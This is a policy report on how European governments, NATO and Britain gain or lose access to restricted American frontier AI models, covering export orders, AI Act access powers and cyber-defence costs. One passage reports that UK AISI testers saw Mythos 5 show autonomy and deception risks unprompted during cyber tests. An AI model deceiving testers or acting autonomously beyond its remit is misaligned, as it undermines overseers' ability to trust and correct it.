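Anthropic and the Commission reached an agreement in September. Regnier confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 but would not get Mythos 5.1, the latest version. UK AISI didn't get 5.1 either, according to a person familiar with the matter, although it had been among the first organisations outside America to test the original. Punto Informatico's *L'Europa mette alla prova Mythos 5 e GPT-6 Astra* reports that ENISA had received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its launch.

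### The Evian summit and Pax Silica

G7 leaders met at Evian in France in June, around the time of the American order. Over lunch, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked them to set up an international AI coalition led by the United States. The coalition would have binding safety rules, shared restrictions on selling chips to adversaries and "structured access" to advanced models for members.

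This is a form of trusted-partner access, and it would suit the companies as well as the allies. If a lab has to decide for itself whether ENISA or a South Korean telecoms company is trustworthy, the US government may disagree with its decision, as it did with Anthropic's. An agreed list of partners would avoid that risk.

Officials elsewhere wanted to help write the rules. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that trusted and strategic partners should be "included in the process" so that countries could apply similar standards instead of having them imposed. In an interview quoted in Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*, President Trump said that "Europe has to be very careful," that Europeans were losing their way as entrepreneurs and that America was far ahead of everyone.

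The coalition had not formed by the time the German Marshall Fund reviewed the matter later in the summer. The Fund found many related initiatives but no political structure connecting them, and proposed a transatlantic working group to settle disputes over access. An EU delegation visited the United States in early July to arrange a regular dialogue on frontier models, chips and cybersecurity, but the two sides were still settling how often to meet and at what level. The September agreement for ENISA came out of talks with Anthropic and covered only that agency and one version of the model, so the EU may have to negotiate again for the next version.

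In late June, while their access to Mythos was cut off, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supply of critical minerals and other things that AI depends on. The Commerce Department lifted its restrictions a few days later, but access for foreign institutions remained uncertain.

The Europeans had reason to join the partnership even though the American government was withholding Mythos, because they need chips whether or not they get the model. They also have something to offer in return. The Netherlands makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and Germany supplies other parts of the industry. The German Marshall Fund argues that no American control on frontier AI can work for long without such countries. If so, the Europeans had leverage in June, but there is no sign that they made their signatures conditional on access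 to models.

A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments had decided to join Pax Silica, work with American suppliers where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere would benefit, since it sells an alternative to the American models.

### Invitation, permission and legal demand

An ally can get access to a restricted American model if the company invites it, the US government allows it, or a law requires the company to open the model for inspection. These routes differ in who decides and what the ally may do with the model afterwards.

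Most access in 2026 came by invitation. A company can act quickly, as Anthropic did with UK AISI, and set its own conditions, but it can also leave out an ally, which then has no way to appeal. ESRB (2026), from the EU board that watches for risks to the financial system, distinguishes models that developers keep highly restricted from those they offer in tiers, with more powerful versions for users who pass stricter checks. Anthropic restricted Mythos heavily, while OpenAI used tiers. In April, government applicants for OpenAI's programme went through the same vetting as businesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). (The Five Eyes are the intelligence-sharing partners America, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.)

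Washington can block an ally's access even when Anthropic is willing to grant it. While the June order was in force, a foreign agency invited by Anthropic still needed a licence. The Commerce Department has since lifted that requirement but can impose another. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey describe Europe's access as granted by a private company, licensed by a foreign government and revocable by that government at will. An ally that wants to keep its access therefore has to stay on good terms with both Anthropic and Washington.

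The EU has also given itself a legal right to seek access to general-purpose AI models. Article 91 of its AI Act lets the Commission require a model's developer to hand over documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying with the Act, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk across the Union, Article 92 lets the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, evaluate the model. The office can request access through an API or other technical means, including access to source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

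These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August. In May Regnier had said that once they did, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed," access to Mythos. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the AI Office, was more cautious. She told the Parliament committee that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction if it wanted to operate in the EU, and said she hoped it would keep to the voluntary code of practice it had signed.

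The Act would not have given the Europeans most of what they wanted. Under Article 92, an AI Office inspector could test the model, for example by measuring how well Mythos breaks into a test network, but hospitals and banks would gain no right to use it. Britain's testing agreements have the same limit. Anthropic might also argue that the Act doesn't apply to a model supplied only to selected partners, because it covers models placed on the EU market. That argument would be harder to make now that Fable, the same underlying model, is on general sale there.

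Punto Informatico presents ENISA's access in September as one of the first practical uses of the Act, and cites Article 55. That article lists the duties of companies with the riskiest models, but the power to demand access is in Article 92. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. In mid-October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called a different matter the first test of enforcement, which also suggests that the Commission had not used its formal powers to get access to Mythos. Those powers may still have helped, since Anthropic knew during the summer that the Commission could soon formally demand access.

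If Washington issued another order like June's while the Commission was demanding access, Anthropic would have to choose between American criminal penalties and a European fine. It would almost certainly obey Washington. The Commission's legal right to demand access is therefore much more useful against an unwilling company than against the American government.

### Why labs hesitate to open models to a regulator

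Anthropic gave UK AISI access within days but argued with the EU for months. It declined to comment to Bloomberg on the September agreement, so its reasons for treating them differently are partly guesswork, but any lab would see giving access to these two institutions very differently.

UK AISI can't fine anybody. If its testers find that a model is dangerous, the lab can fix the problem before release. If the AI Office found the same problem, the finding could become evidence in a case against the company. ENISA is separate from the AI Office, but both are EU bodies, so a lab's lawyers would want to know whether ENISA could pass on what it found. This may be one reason the type and scope of access took so long to settle, though neither side has confirmed it.

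The British institute also has more people who know how to test frontier models. Farrell explains that it can pay technical experts twice the normal civil-service salary because the government counts the cost as research spending. The AI Office hires its specialists on yearly contracts, renewable for up to six years in total. In April it still had not filled the post of lead scientific adviser that it advertised in late 2024, and officials there reportedly thought it had too few staff to deal with a major crisis. A lab gets less useful feedback from an understaffed tester and has more reason to worry about mistakes.

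Every new user of Mythos gives thieves another way to reach it. An intruder who took over an ENISA account could use the model to attack the systems ENISA was trying to protect. This is a good reason to set security conditions, which Anthropic also imposes on companies. It's a weaker reason to refuse an agency altogether when about 200 other organisations are in the programme, unless the agency's security is worse than theirs.

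The case for giving regulators access is still strong. Farrell wants Europe to combine British expertise with EU legal powers because UK AISI can't block a release. A lab can always withdraw its invitation to a tester it finds inconvenient. UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1, which doesn't prove that this happened but does show that an early invitation doesn't guarantee later access.

Testers also look for dangers that a user searching for software flaws might miss. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey report that Mythos 5 behaved alarmingly during cyber tests in July. UK AISI said this was the first time it had seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

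### What European agencies have found

The best European figures come from a November review by ENISA and CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU institutions' networks. They used several frontier models, including OpenAI's, to examine 27 software projects. The projects' maintainers assessed 88 potential flaws and confirmed 95% as real, according to Help Net Security's *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (2026).

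The high rate matters because maintainers, who are often volunteers, have to check every report. They would have wasted a lot of time if half of the 88 had been false alarms. But the rate doesn't show how many flaws the models missed or how serious the confirmed ones were. Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026) adds that the agencies reportedly tested source code rather than applications as they ran. A flaw in source code may be impossible to exploit if another part of the system blocks the attack.

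CERT Polska, Poland's national cybersecurity response team, used OpenAI models to help find six vulnerabilities in RouterOS, the software on network equipment made by the Latvian company MikroTik, and tested its findings on real systems. MikroTik released fixes, and the Polish team confirmed that the fixes stopped attacks it had already seen, so attackers were probably exploiting at least some of the flaws before MikroTik fixed them. ENISA separately used OpenAI models to find four vulnerabilities in software that EU institutions use, and fixes are available for all four.

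OpenAI publicised most of these results in *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, a post of 17 November that also covers NATO's use of the company's models. OpenAI had an obvious interest in choosing successes, but the agencies directed the work and outside maintainers confirmed the 84 flaws, so the findings don't depend only on OpenAI's account.

Nobody has published comparable European results for Mythos. Anthropic said in a June post that its first partners, about 50 organisations, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own, often enormous, codebases. The post did not say how many of the findings had turned out to be false. The two sets of figures therefore can't show whether ENISA would have found more with Mythos, although they do show that European agencies could find and repair real flaws with the models available to them.

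In November the Commission confirmed that an AI-assisted attack had disrupted some of its services. It took certain systems offline and found no evidence of stolen data, according to Arghire (2026), in *European Commission Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattack Disrupted Services*. ENISA had been testing Mythos 5 for about two months by then, but one agency's access does little for another institution until someone uses the model to check and repair that institution's systems.

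Anthropic says that checking, reporting and fixing flaws now holds defenders back more than finding them does. In an ENISA survey, 45% of companies that run IT systems for other organisations took more than three months to apply critical fixes to critical systems, and 43% had not assessed their own security for a full year. Attackers can turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack within days, and sometimes within minutes. Models can write fixes too, but somebody still has to test them, because a faulty automatic update could break a hospital's booking system. For a company that needs three months to install a fix it already has, access to Mythos would mostly add to the backlog of fixes.

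## NATO's use of American AI models

NATO also uses American AI models on its own networks. Its military headquarters have had AI software from Palantir, an American company, since 2025, and on 17 November 2026 OpenAI announced that the alliance's technology agency was using OpenAI's cyber-defence models. Both agreements are with NATO itself, which owns very little of the military equipment its 32 members would use in a war. The members still have to find models for their own armies, ministries and hospitals.

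### Who buys technology for NATO

The NATO Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) runs and protects the networks that connect the alliance's headquarters, commands and missions. Members pay for these networks jointly. Their joint budgets came to about €4.6 billion in 2025, roughly 0.3% of their total defence spending. Nearly all the rest went to national forces. Germany, for example, buys its own army's radios and software, and a German agency defends the government's computers.

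AI CERTs, a company that certifies AI skills, writes that NATO rarely buys commercial software centrally and that individual states or NCIA sponsor projects instead. For example, NCIA can use OpenAI's models to check the software on a Portuguese officer's computer at a NATO command. Her computer at home in Lisbon is Portugal's responsibility, so Portugal needs its own agreement with OpenAI to check it the same way.

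OpenAI also distinguishes between NATO and its member states. It describes the models as available to "NATO's core institutions" and separately lists the national agencies that use them, in France, Germany and Poland. Ukraine isn't in NATO, but its digital ministry uses the models to defend civilian infrastructure, according to Help Net Security. A country's access therefore depends on whether one of its agencies has an agreement with OpenAI, regardless of NATO membership.

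Some members also build their own tools. The Government of Canada's *CAFCYBERCOM showcases new AI cyber tool at NATO exercise* (2026) describes one that the Canadian military's cyber command took to CWIX, an exercise where members test whether their systems work together. The tool won a place in the exercise's "Innovation Spotlight". Another member that wanted the tool on its own network would still have to arrange that with Canada.

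### The Palantir agreement

Palantir makes software for combining and searching large amounts of data. In March 2025 NCIA bought a version of the company's Maven Smart System for Allied Command Operations, the part of NATO that plans and commands its military operations. The system shows satellite images, reports and the positions of forces on one screen, and uses AI to pick out likely objects of interest and summarise text. It grew out of Project Maven, the Pentagon contract that Google's staff protested against in 2018.

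The Los Angeles Times article *Wary of Washington, Europe frets it will be left behind* reports that NATO signed after just six months of negotiations and treats this as a sign of urgency. The article appeared during the June 2025 summit in The Hague, where European officials already worried that America would turn its attention to China and leave them behind in military AI.

Palantir, which is not a frontier lab, makes software that can connect a customer's data to other companies' language models. A NATO command that relies on Maven may therefore depend on both Palantir and a model developer. Which models NATO's version uses isn't public.

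### OpenAI's talks with NATO in March 2026

On 27 February 2026, as talks between the Pentagon and Anthropic collapsed, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon. Within days it was also considering a contract with NATO. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, at first gave the impression that the contract would cover all of NATO's networks, but a spokesperson then said he had misspoken and that the talks concerned only unclassified networks, Techzine reports. NATO did not publicly confirm any talks, according to domain-b's *OpenAI weighing contract to deploy AI on NATO networks, source says*.

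The correction greatly lowered the stakes. An unclassified network carries things like schedules, forms and letters to suppliers, while war plans and intelligence reports travel on separate networks. If OpenAI withdrew a writing assistant from the unclassified network, staff would have to summarise documents themselves. AI CERTs says NATO counts information below "NATO RESTRICTED" as unclassified but still controls who may see it. Suppliers can get approval for such a network more easily because the equipment needs less strict cryptographic separation, though NATO still requires strong access controls and continuous monitoring.

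It is unclear whether these talks led to the cyber-defence arrangement that OpenAI announced in November. NATO reportedly joined Project Glasswing in between, but that claim comes from Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's account, which is partly mistaken. The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO’s Ankara summit* describes the project's June expansion as including the EU and doesn't mention NATO, so NATO's membership remains unconfirmed.

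### The November announcement

OpenAI made the announcement during NATO Edge, a technology conference in Izmir, Turkey. NCIA gets the models through Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted defenders, and may use them to review software, investigate suspicious activity, check whether suspected flaws are real, and write and test fixes. OpenAI said NATO had used "up to 300 billion raw input and output tokens per month". According to the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak, Dylan Browne, who runs NCIA, called such models "a generational leap in cyber security" in a statement for the announcement.

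Daybreak has more than one level of access. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from before GPT-6, links Daybreak Blue to GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, and Daybreak Red to GPT-5.6 Cyber. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Cyber*, that model requires separate approval and is for advanced work such as proving that an attacker could exploit a flaw. OpenAI has not said which level NATO has.

According to Fox and Lion, the company also supplied Daybreak for Crossed Swords, a cyber exercise that a NATO-accredited training centre held in Tallinn from 2 to 6 November. Participants used it to build and test AI agents, programs that carry out a series of steps on their own, and practised supervising them. This is sensible training, but it also means defenders from several countries are learning the job on one company's product.

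### What 300 billion tokens cost

A token is a fragment of text, on average about three-quarters of an English word. OpenAI charges separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. The table shows what 300 billion tokens would cost at published prices, assuming 90% of them are input. The assumed share is high because a model reviewing code reads far more than it writes.

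| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of 300 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | $0.8 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $1.7 million |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | $12.50 / $75 | $5.6 million |
| GPT-6 Cyber | $20 / $100 | $8.4 million |

The prices for the GPT-5.6 models come from OpenAI. *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) gives the price of GPT-6 Sol, and the price of GPT-6 Cyber comes from *GPT-6-Cyber* in TrustList, a software directory. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber twelve days before the announcement, at first only to selected customers, so it can't account for much of NATO's use. If NATO mostly used the specialised model available before then, its busiest month would have cost about $5.6 million at list price.

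The actual bill could easily be half that. OpenAI charges only a tenth of the normal input price for text it has recently processed and stored, and an agent working on one program sends much of the same code again at every step. If 80% of the input qualified for this discount, the bill would fall from $5.6 million to about $3.2 million, excluding a charge for storing the text. But if a fifth of the tokens were output and no discount applied, the bill would rise to $7.5 million. NATO may also pay less than the list price. Under *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, OpenAI promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and other help for people who protect essential services, though it is unclear whether NATO qualifies.

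"Up to" also implies that 300 billion was a peak, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not specify the period the figure covers. Twelve months at that level would cost about $67 million, a little over 1% of NATO's joint budgets. Many members could afford that from their national budgets, so getting and keeping OpenAI's approval is harder for them than paying for the use.

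### What the volume does not show

Sky TG24's *Cybersicurezza, accordo tra OpenAI e NATO* (2026) points out that the number of tokens doesn't directly measure how effective the work is. For example, an agent that reads 100,000 tokens of code and notes at each step and takes 100 steps to investigate one suspected flaw would use 10 million tokens. At that rate, 300 billion tokens would be enough for 30,000 investigations in a month. For the same bill, those investigations might uncover hundreds of serious flaws, produce 30,000 false alarms, or examine the same few programs repeatedly because the agents were badly designed.

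For ENISA and the Polish cyber team, OpenAI reported specific flaws that software makers had fixed, but for NATO it reported only a volume. NATO has good reason not to publish a list of weaknesses in its military networks, but it could release summary figures, such as the share of reported flaws that turned out to be real and the average time to fix them.

Browne said that wider use would teach NCIA about token consumption and costs, and help it "optimise costs, evaluate competing solutions and make informed procurement decisions". This sounds like a large trial in which NCIA is still working out what it gets for the money, and the mention of competing solutions suggests that it hasn't settled on OpenAI permanently.

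### The Ankara summit

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the Commerce Department lifted its restrictions on Mythos and Fable. Allies knew how much they were missing, because Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified US systems within hours during a government test, The Next Web reports.

The agenda included new technologies, but an official told Politico beforehand that AI and cyber would get only brief mentions in the closing statement. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who used to lead NATO's cyber policy, said that allies avoid formal discussion of subjects they disagree on, and that she expected talks on the sidelines instead. NATO decides by consensus, so any text promising members access to American models would have needed American consent.

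Senator Jeanne Shaheen planned to go, in part to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access. The State Department's cyber bureau, which was being reorganised, was not sending anyone. A department spokesperson said every ally must adopt "trusted leading-edge AI capabilities", which leaves open who decides what is trusted and what an ally should do if the United States denies it access to those capabilities.

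The summit did not settle the matter, and the German Marshall Fund still found no political structure for allied access later in the summer.

### The Pentagon's claim and the European reply

In September Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a cybersecurity conference in Washington that NATO and Five Eyes partners lacked America's experience and scale. "They don't have the resources that we do," he said. He said his office was helping them avoid mistakes the Pentagon had made.

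Stanley is right that US allies have less money for military AI. The Next Web's *Pentagon AI chief says US allies lack the resources to keep pace* reports that the Pentagon has committed about $800 million through contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and that no European defence ministry has an AI budget on that scale. But the article warns that allies who learn military AI from the Pentagon will probably end up with the same suppliers and technical choices. Stanley's remarks support buying American systems now, whether or not he intended that.

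European governments and defence companies had already argued that dependence on American systems could itself become a military weakness. They also dispute how much scale matters. Ukraine has far less money and computing power than the Five Eyes countries, yet it has fought effectively with cheap autonomous weapons that it improves every few weeks. A ministry with a small budget can also try several suppliers and drop any that disappoint, without being tied to a multi-year programme.

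The Ukrainian example applies well to drones but poorly to software security. A drone maker can compensate for a weaker model with cheap hardware and quick redesign, but a defender looking for a subtle mistake in millions of lines of code benefits directly from a more capable model. Ukraine uses OpenAI's models for that job.

The best-known European alternative is the partnership that Helsing and Mistral formed in 2025. Helsing, a German company founded in 2021, writes software for weapons, military vehicles and operational planning. It says its systems have been used in fighter jets and in drones in Ukraine. The companies want to put AI models into military equipment so it can better interpret its surroundings, communicate with operators and support their decisions, according to International Business Times UK's *Why OpenAI And Anthropic Have Suddenly Become NATO's Most Powerful New Weapons*.

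Mistral's low scores in the general rankings matter less here because a model in a vehicle near the front has to be small and keep working when the enemy jams its connection. The largest American models run in distant data centres, so they are unsuitable. The partnership could make European armies less dependent on American AI in the field without giving NCIA a substitute for Daybreak, since coding is one of Mistral's weakest areas.

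### The case for depending on American models

Interoperability, the ability of members' forces to work together, is a standard argument for common equipment, and it applies well to Maven. If every NATO headquarters uses the same system, a Norwegian officer and an Italian one see the same map and can take over each other's work. The argument has little bearing on Daybreak, because if a Danish team used a French model to find a software flaw and a Polish team used an American one, the software's maker would still issue the same kind of fix to everyone.

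Speed is a better argument for Daybreak. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, told Politico that every AI capability available to adversaries is also available to allies if they move first. NCIA could start using OpenAI's models without buying chips or building a data centre, but a European model of equal ability may be years away.

No other supplier matches the American labs, and this is the hardest point for critics to answer. Mistral, Europe's leading lab, is well behind them. If NATO refused the best tools for finding flaws, it would leave more flaws for Russian intelligence to find. That harm would be continuous, whereas an American withdrawal may never happen.

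The harm from a withdrawal would also depend on the product. If OpenAI closed NCIA's accounts, the flaws the agency had already fixed would stay fixed, and it would lose only help in finding new ones. If Maven stopped during a crisis, commanders would lose a tool they were using at the time. It makes sense for NATO to accept more dependence for finding flaws than for Maven, and to keep practising an older way of working in case Maven stops.

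### How a dispute among members could interrupt access

The United States has withdrawn military technology from an ally before. In 2019 it expelled Turkey from the F-35 fighter programme for buying Russian air-defence missiles, although Turkey was a programme partner and had already paid for aircraft. In March 2025 it paused intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week, and an American satellite company cut Ukrainian users off from images that the US government had bought. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that aligning with a superpower does not guarantee access to the most advanced AI models in a crisis.

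President Trump has repeatedly said that the United States should own Greenland, which belongs to Denmark, a NATO member. If the dispute became serious, the US government could require a licence for supplying AI models to Denmark, and a Danish agency might lose its accounts the same day. Denmark could raise this at NATO, but the alliance could not issue a joint objection without American agreement.

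NCIA's access would probably be safer than Denmark's, because American officers also rely on NATO's networks. Those officers include the alliance's supreme commander in Europe, who has always been an American. Cutting off NCIA would weaken their defences along with everyone else's. Washington could instead tell the agency to keep its Danish staff from using the models, much as the June order barred people by nationality.

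NATO could also lose access by accident. As written, the June order covered any use of Anthropic's two models at NCIA's offices in Belgium and the Netherlands. Another order drafted in a hurry, over a flaw unrelated to NATO, could interrupt the alliance's work for weeks before anyone arranged an exception.

### Contract terms and on-site models

A long notice period would protect NATO from its supplier's ordinary business decisions. According to TrustList, OpenAI will retire the preview version of GPT-5.5-Cyber on 1 February 2027, less than nine months after offering that model to the EU. OpenAI also lets customers choose "the latest Daybreak model" instead of a named one, and adjusts the price whenever it substitutes a newer model. On the assumptions above, a move from GPT-5.6 Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber would raise a customer's bill by about half. A contract could fix the model and the price for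 a set time.

Such a clause would not bind the American government, because OpenAI has to obey an export order whatever it has promised a customer. A standing licence for NATO's own bodies, issued in advance by the Commerce Department, would help more. The department could still revoke it, but officials would have to decide specifically about NATO, and the licence could require them to consult the alliance first. Techzine lists European servers among the likely demands of European governments. These would help with data protection but leave OpenAI just as subject to American law.

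The strongest protection is a copy of the model on NATO's own machines. Nobody could switch it off remotely, whereas only the United States can release the American nuclear bombs stored in Europe. But the copy would become outdated, and running it would take many chips. The developer would also have to trust NATO with weights worth billions of dollars, Washington would have to allow their export, and the contract might forbid NATO from using them after a withdrawal.

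OpenAI seems unlikely to agree to this. Techzine reports that even the Pentagon gets OpenAI's models only through the cloud, with security-cleared OpenAI employees involved. Google is more flexible. In November 2025 it announced that NCIA had bought an offline version of its cloud for a NATO training and analysis centre in Poland. Google offers Gemini for such installations, but it is not publicly known whether NATO runs Gemini there or could keep running it against Google's wishes. Smaller companies also sell on-site models. Alias Robotics' *Military-Grade Sovereign AI* claims success for the company's own language models at Locked Shields 2026, a large cyber exercise organised by the centre behind Crossed Swords, but the company is describing a product it sells.

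The terms of NATO's arrangement with OpenAI are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it includes a notice period or a guarantee of continued service. OpenAI has said it is "fully committed" to NATO's principles for responsible AI, and it has published wording from its Pentagon contract that permits "all lawful purposes" with limits on autonomous weapons. Both concern how the customer may use the models, and neither obliges OpenAI to keep supplying them.

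As a precaution, NCIA could repeat some of its OpenAI work on an open-weight model running on its own computers and count how many confirmed flaws that model misses. It would need nobody's permission, and the test would cost little compared with the millions it may be spending each month. The agency would learn how much it stands to lose if its accounts close.

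## Britain: hosting American laboratories or building its own model

British governments have tried to secure AI for the country's armed forces, public services and businesses in two ways. They have invited American labs to open offices and data centres in Britain, and they have backed British companies that might supply alternatives. Keir Starmer's government did both in 2026. Andy Burnham, who replaced him as prime minister in July, abolished the department responsible but has continued both policies.

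### Bringing American labs to London

Shehadi reports in *UK seeks AI sovereignty while US tech companies expand in London* that by late April 2026 Anthropic had announced London offices for 800 people and OpenAI had said it would double its London staff of 200. Anthropic had about 200 employees in Britain that month, including 60 researchers, according to *Guvernul britanic încearcă să atragă startup-ul AI Anthropic*, Mediafax's Romanian summary of a Financial Times report.

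The government courted Anthropic during its dispute with the Pentagon. The Financial Times reported on 5 April that the technology department, DSIT, had drafted offers ranging from a bigger London office to a dual listing of Anthropic's shares in London and New York. Starmer's office supported the work, according to The Straits Times' *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT reports*. City AM's *UK eyes London expansion for Anthropic after US defence clash* adds that Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about a week after the Pentagon blacklisted the company. Khan promised a "stable, proportionate and pro-innovation environment".

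It's less clear that Britain's efforts to attract Anthropic worked. Officials planned to present their offers when Amodei visited in late May, but Anthropic announced the new offices about a month earlier. Informal talks may have helped, since Feryal Clarke, a former AI minister, told Shehadi that the government regularly speaks to American companies about expanding. But she thought the main attraction was Britain's skilled workforce, which was there before the dispute.

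Britain did not get the dual listing, which one person familiar with the plans had called "the dream". In November Anthropic said it would list on Nasdaq and offer shares to the British public through an investment platform, according to Law360's *Anthropic Taps RetailBook For UK Shares Offer As Part Of IPO*. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Anthropic Loophole Could Cost UK Secondary Listings* warn that other American-listed companies may do the same rather than also list in London.

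### Data centres without power

American companies have found it much harder to build data centres in Britain than to open offices there. In September 2025, around President Trump's state visit, they pledged about £31 billion of technology investment. This included Stargate UK, a joint data-centre project by OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia and the London company Nscale, which builds and rents out AI data centres.

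OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026 because of energy costs and uncertainty about copyright. Energy costs British industry four times as much as it does in Texas, according to Hindustan Times' *What Britain needs to do to grasp its big opportunities in AI*. Training a model involves copying huge amounts of text, so a lab that trains in Britain needs to know whether it must get the authors' permission. A data centre that only ran finished models would face much less copyright risk but would still have to pay for the electricity.

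The project was still on hold in October, though OpenAI said it continued to explore it, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026). By then Microsoft had also reportedly pulled out of a £2 billion Nscale data centre at Loughton, north-east of London, which was to have 23,040 Nvidia chips. Microsoft was the site's only publicly announced customer, according to Collins's *Microsoft ditches residency plans at UK's largest data center* (2026). The centre was due to open in 2027, but grid officials had reportedly told Nscale not to expect electricity there until the 2030s. Neither company has publicly blamed the power supply.

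The local council had approved the Loughton site in mid-2026 after the investment minister, Lord Stockwood, wrote to its chief executive urging approval. Ministers could therefore help with planning permission but had no quick way to supply electricity. The strategy hasn't failed entirely, since Google has reportedly agreed to use another Nscale site in west London.

Nscale's largest known contract will add nothing to Britain's computing capacity, because the machines will be in West Virginia. *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in August to rent $45 billion of capacity from the company over six years, which is more than the whole state-visit package of about $42 billion. A British company will own or operate the machines, and the US government will be able to shut them down.

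### Kendall's speech and the £500 million fund

On 28 April Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said at the defence institute RUSI that AI sovereignty for Britain meant "reducing over-dependencies and increasing resilience in key national strategic priorities". She promised to back more British AI companies and work with other middle-sized powers on regulation. She said this was not isolationism.

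This definition is modest because it doesn't require Britain to do without American models. The health service could keep using one as long as it had a tolerable replacement. Her definition also lets the government pursue both strategies without contradicting itself, but it gives no way to tell when a dependency has become excessive.

The government's main tool for this is Sovereign AI, a £500 million programme launched in April. It invests in young British companies, gives them time on public supercomputers and helps them get visas for researchers quickly. The government had announced a £40 million state-backed research lab in March. In June, Starmer announced a strategy for British-controlled compute and £1.1 billion for the chip industry, according to Computer Weekly's *Starmer announces sovereign compute strategy amid £1.1bn chip investment* (2026).

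These sums are small by frontier lab standards. The whole £500 million is about 1.5% of what Anthropic has agreed to pay Nscale, and the government is dividing it among many companies.

It is also hard to decide which companies count as British. Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* gives Isomorphic Labs as an example of the domestic firms the fund invests in, but Isomorphic is an Alphabet company. Supporters of such investments could cite the trade body techUK, which wants the programme's procurement scheme to judge companies by what they build, whom they employ and what they invest in Britain, whatever their origin. DeepMind would also qualify by that standard. But investing in an Alphabet company does little to reduce dependence on American owners, if that is the aim.

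### Lumen Sovereign

In June the London company Cosine announced that a group of large institutions would help it design Lumen Sovereign, which it calls Britain's first sovereign frontier model. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain’s first sovereign frontier model* (2026) lists among the members the arms and engineering companies BAE Systems, Babcock, Thales UK and Leonardo UK, the telecoms company BT and several banks. Thales UK and Leonardo UK are subsidiaries of a French and an Italian group, respectively. Vodafone's business division joined in July.

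Cosine intends the model for work that customers don't want to send to a foreign supplier, such as testing their own cyber defences, checking bank transactions for money laundering and reviewing legal documents. Customers would run it on their own machines, without an internet connection if necessary. An American order like the one in June could not switch off a copy already installed.

The announcement gave no budget. The members signed memoranda of understanding for the design phase, in which they help to set the model's uses, security requirements and governance standards. The memoranda do not commit them to pay for the training or buy the model. The government is contributing compute on Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol in which it has invested £225 million, according to Mobile News' *Vodafone backs AI platform to keep government data off foreign systems*. The Loughton data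 centre was to cost about nine times as much. Cosine will have to share Isambard-AI with medical, climate and AI-safety researchers.

Cosine says it will train Lumen from scratch on its own data instead of adapting an open-weight model. This costs more and probably produces a weaker model than adapting one of the best Chinese ones would. But an arms company may reasonably want to know everything that went into a model before giving the model access to its designs.

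Progress has been hard to see from outside. Cosine aimed to have Lumen ready for use by the end of 2026. In July training had not begun, and in September the Welsh government agreed to supply data and expertise to improve the model's Welsh, according to Nation.Cymru's *Welsh Government partners with AI firm to advance Welsh-language AI*. In late October techUK's *Sovereign AI for Central Government* still described Lumen as "being developed". Cosine may yet meet its target, but it was still gathering Welsh data in September, which left little time for training and testing.

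Even if Lumen arrives on time, it probably won't be a frontier model in the ordinary sense, because it has so little compute. It could still be good enough to sort money-laundering alerts. It looks less promising for finding subtle flaws in software, because the best American models have a large lead in that area.

Besides Lumen, Britain has a model from Flower Labs, a Cambridge University spinout. Tech.eu's *Cambridge University spinout launches AI model "competitive" with OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) describes the model, released in September, as "competitive" with those of the two American companies. That is Flower Labs' sales pitch, and independent test results would be a better guide.

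### What Burnham changed

Burnham abolished DSIT within days of taking office. He moved responsibility for AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, according to its *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). He also created an AI taskforce at the centre of government. Science and innovation went to an enlarged business department, which now shares control of the Sovereign AI fund with the Cabinet Office.

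Britain no longer has a technology secretary, but Kanishka Narayan, already the AI minister, now attends cabinet. In ITPro's *AI minister secures cabinet seat as DSIT merged with new business department*, Narayan presented this as a sign of Burnham's commitment to AI. Ball (2026) writes in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that the changes have scattered technology policy across government.

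Matt Clifford, a former government adviser on AI, called the abolition of DSIT "a big mistake" that would waste time, and Ian Hogarth, who chairs UK AISI, warned that random reorganisations make civil servants leave. Raconteur cites industry estimates that the change could take up six months. Kendall said in January that Britain had two years to secure a place in AI. Both figures are rough guesses, but if they are right, the reorganisation could use up a quarter of that time.

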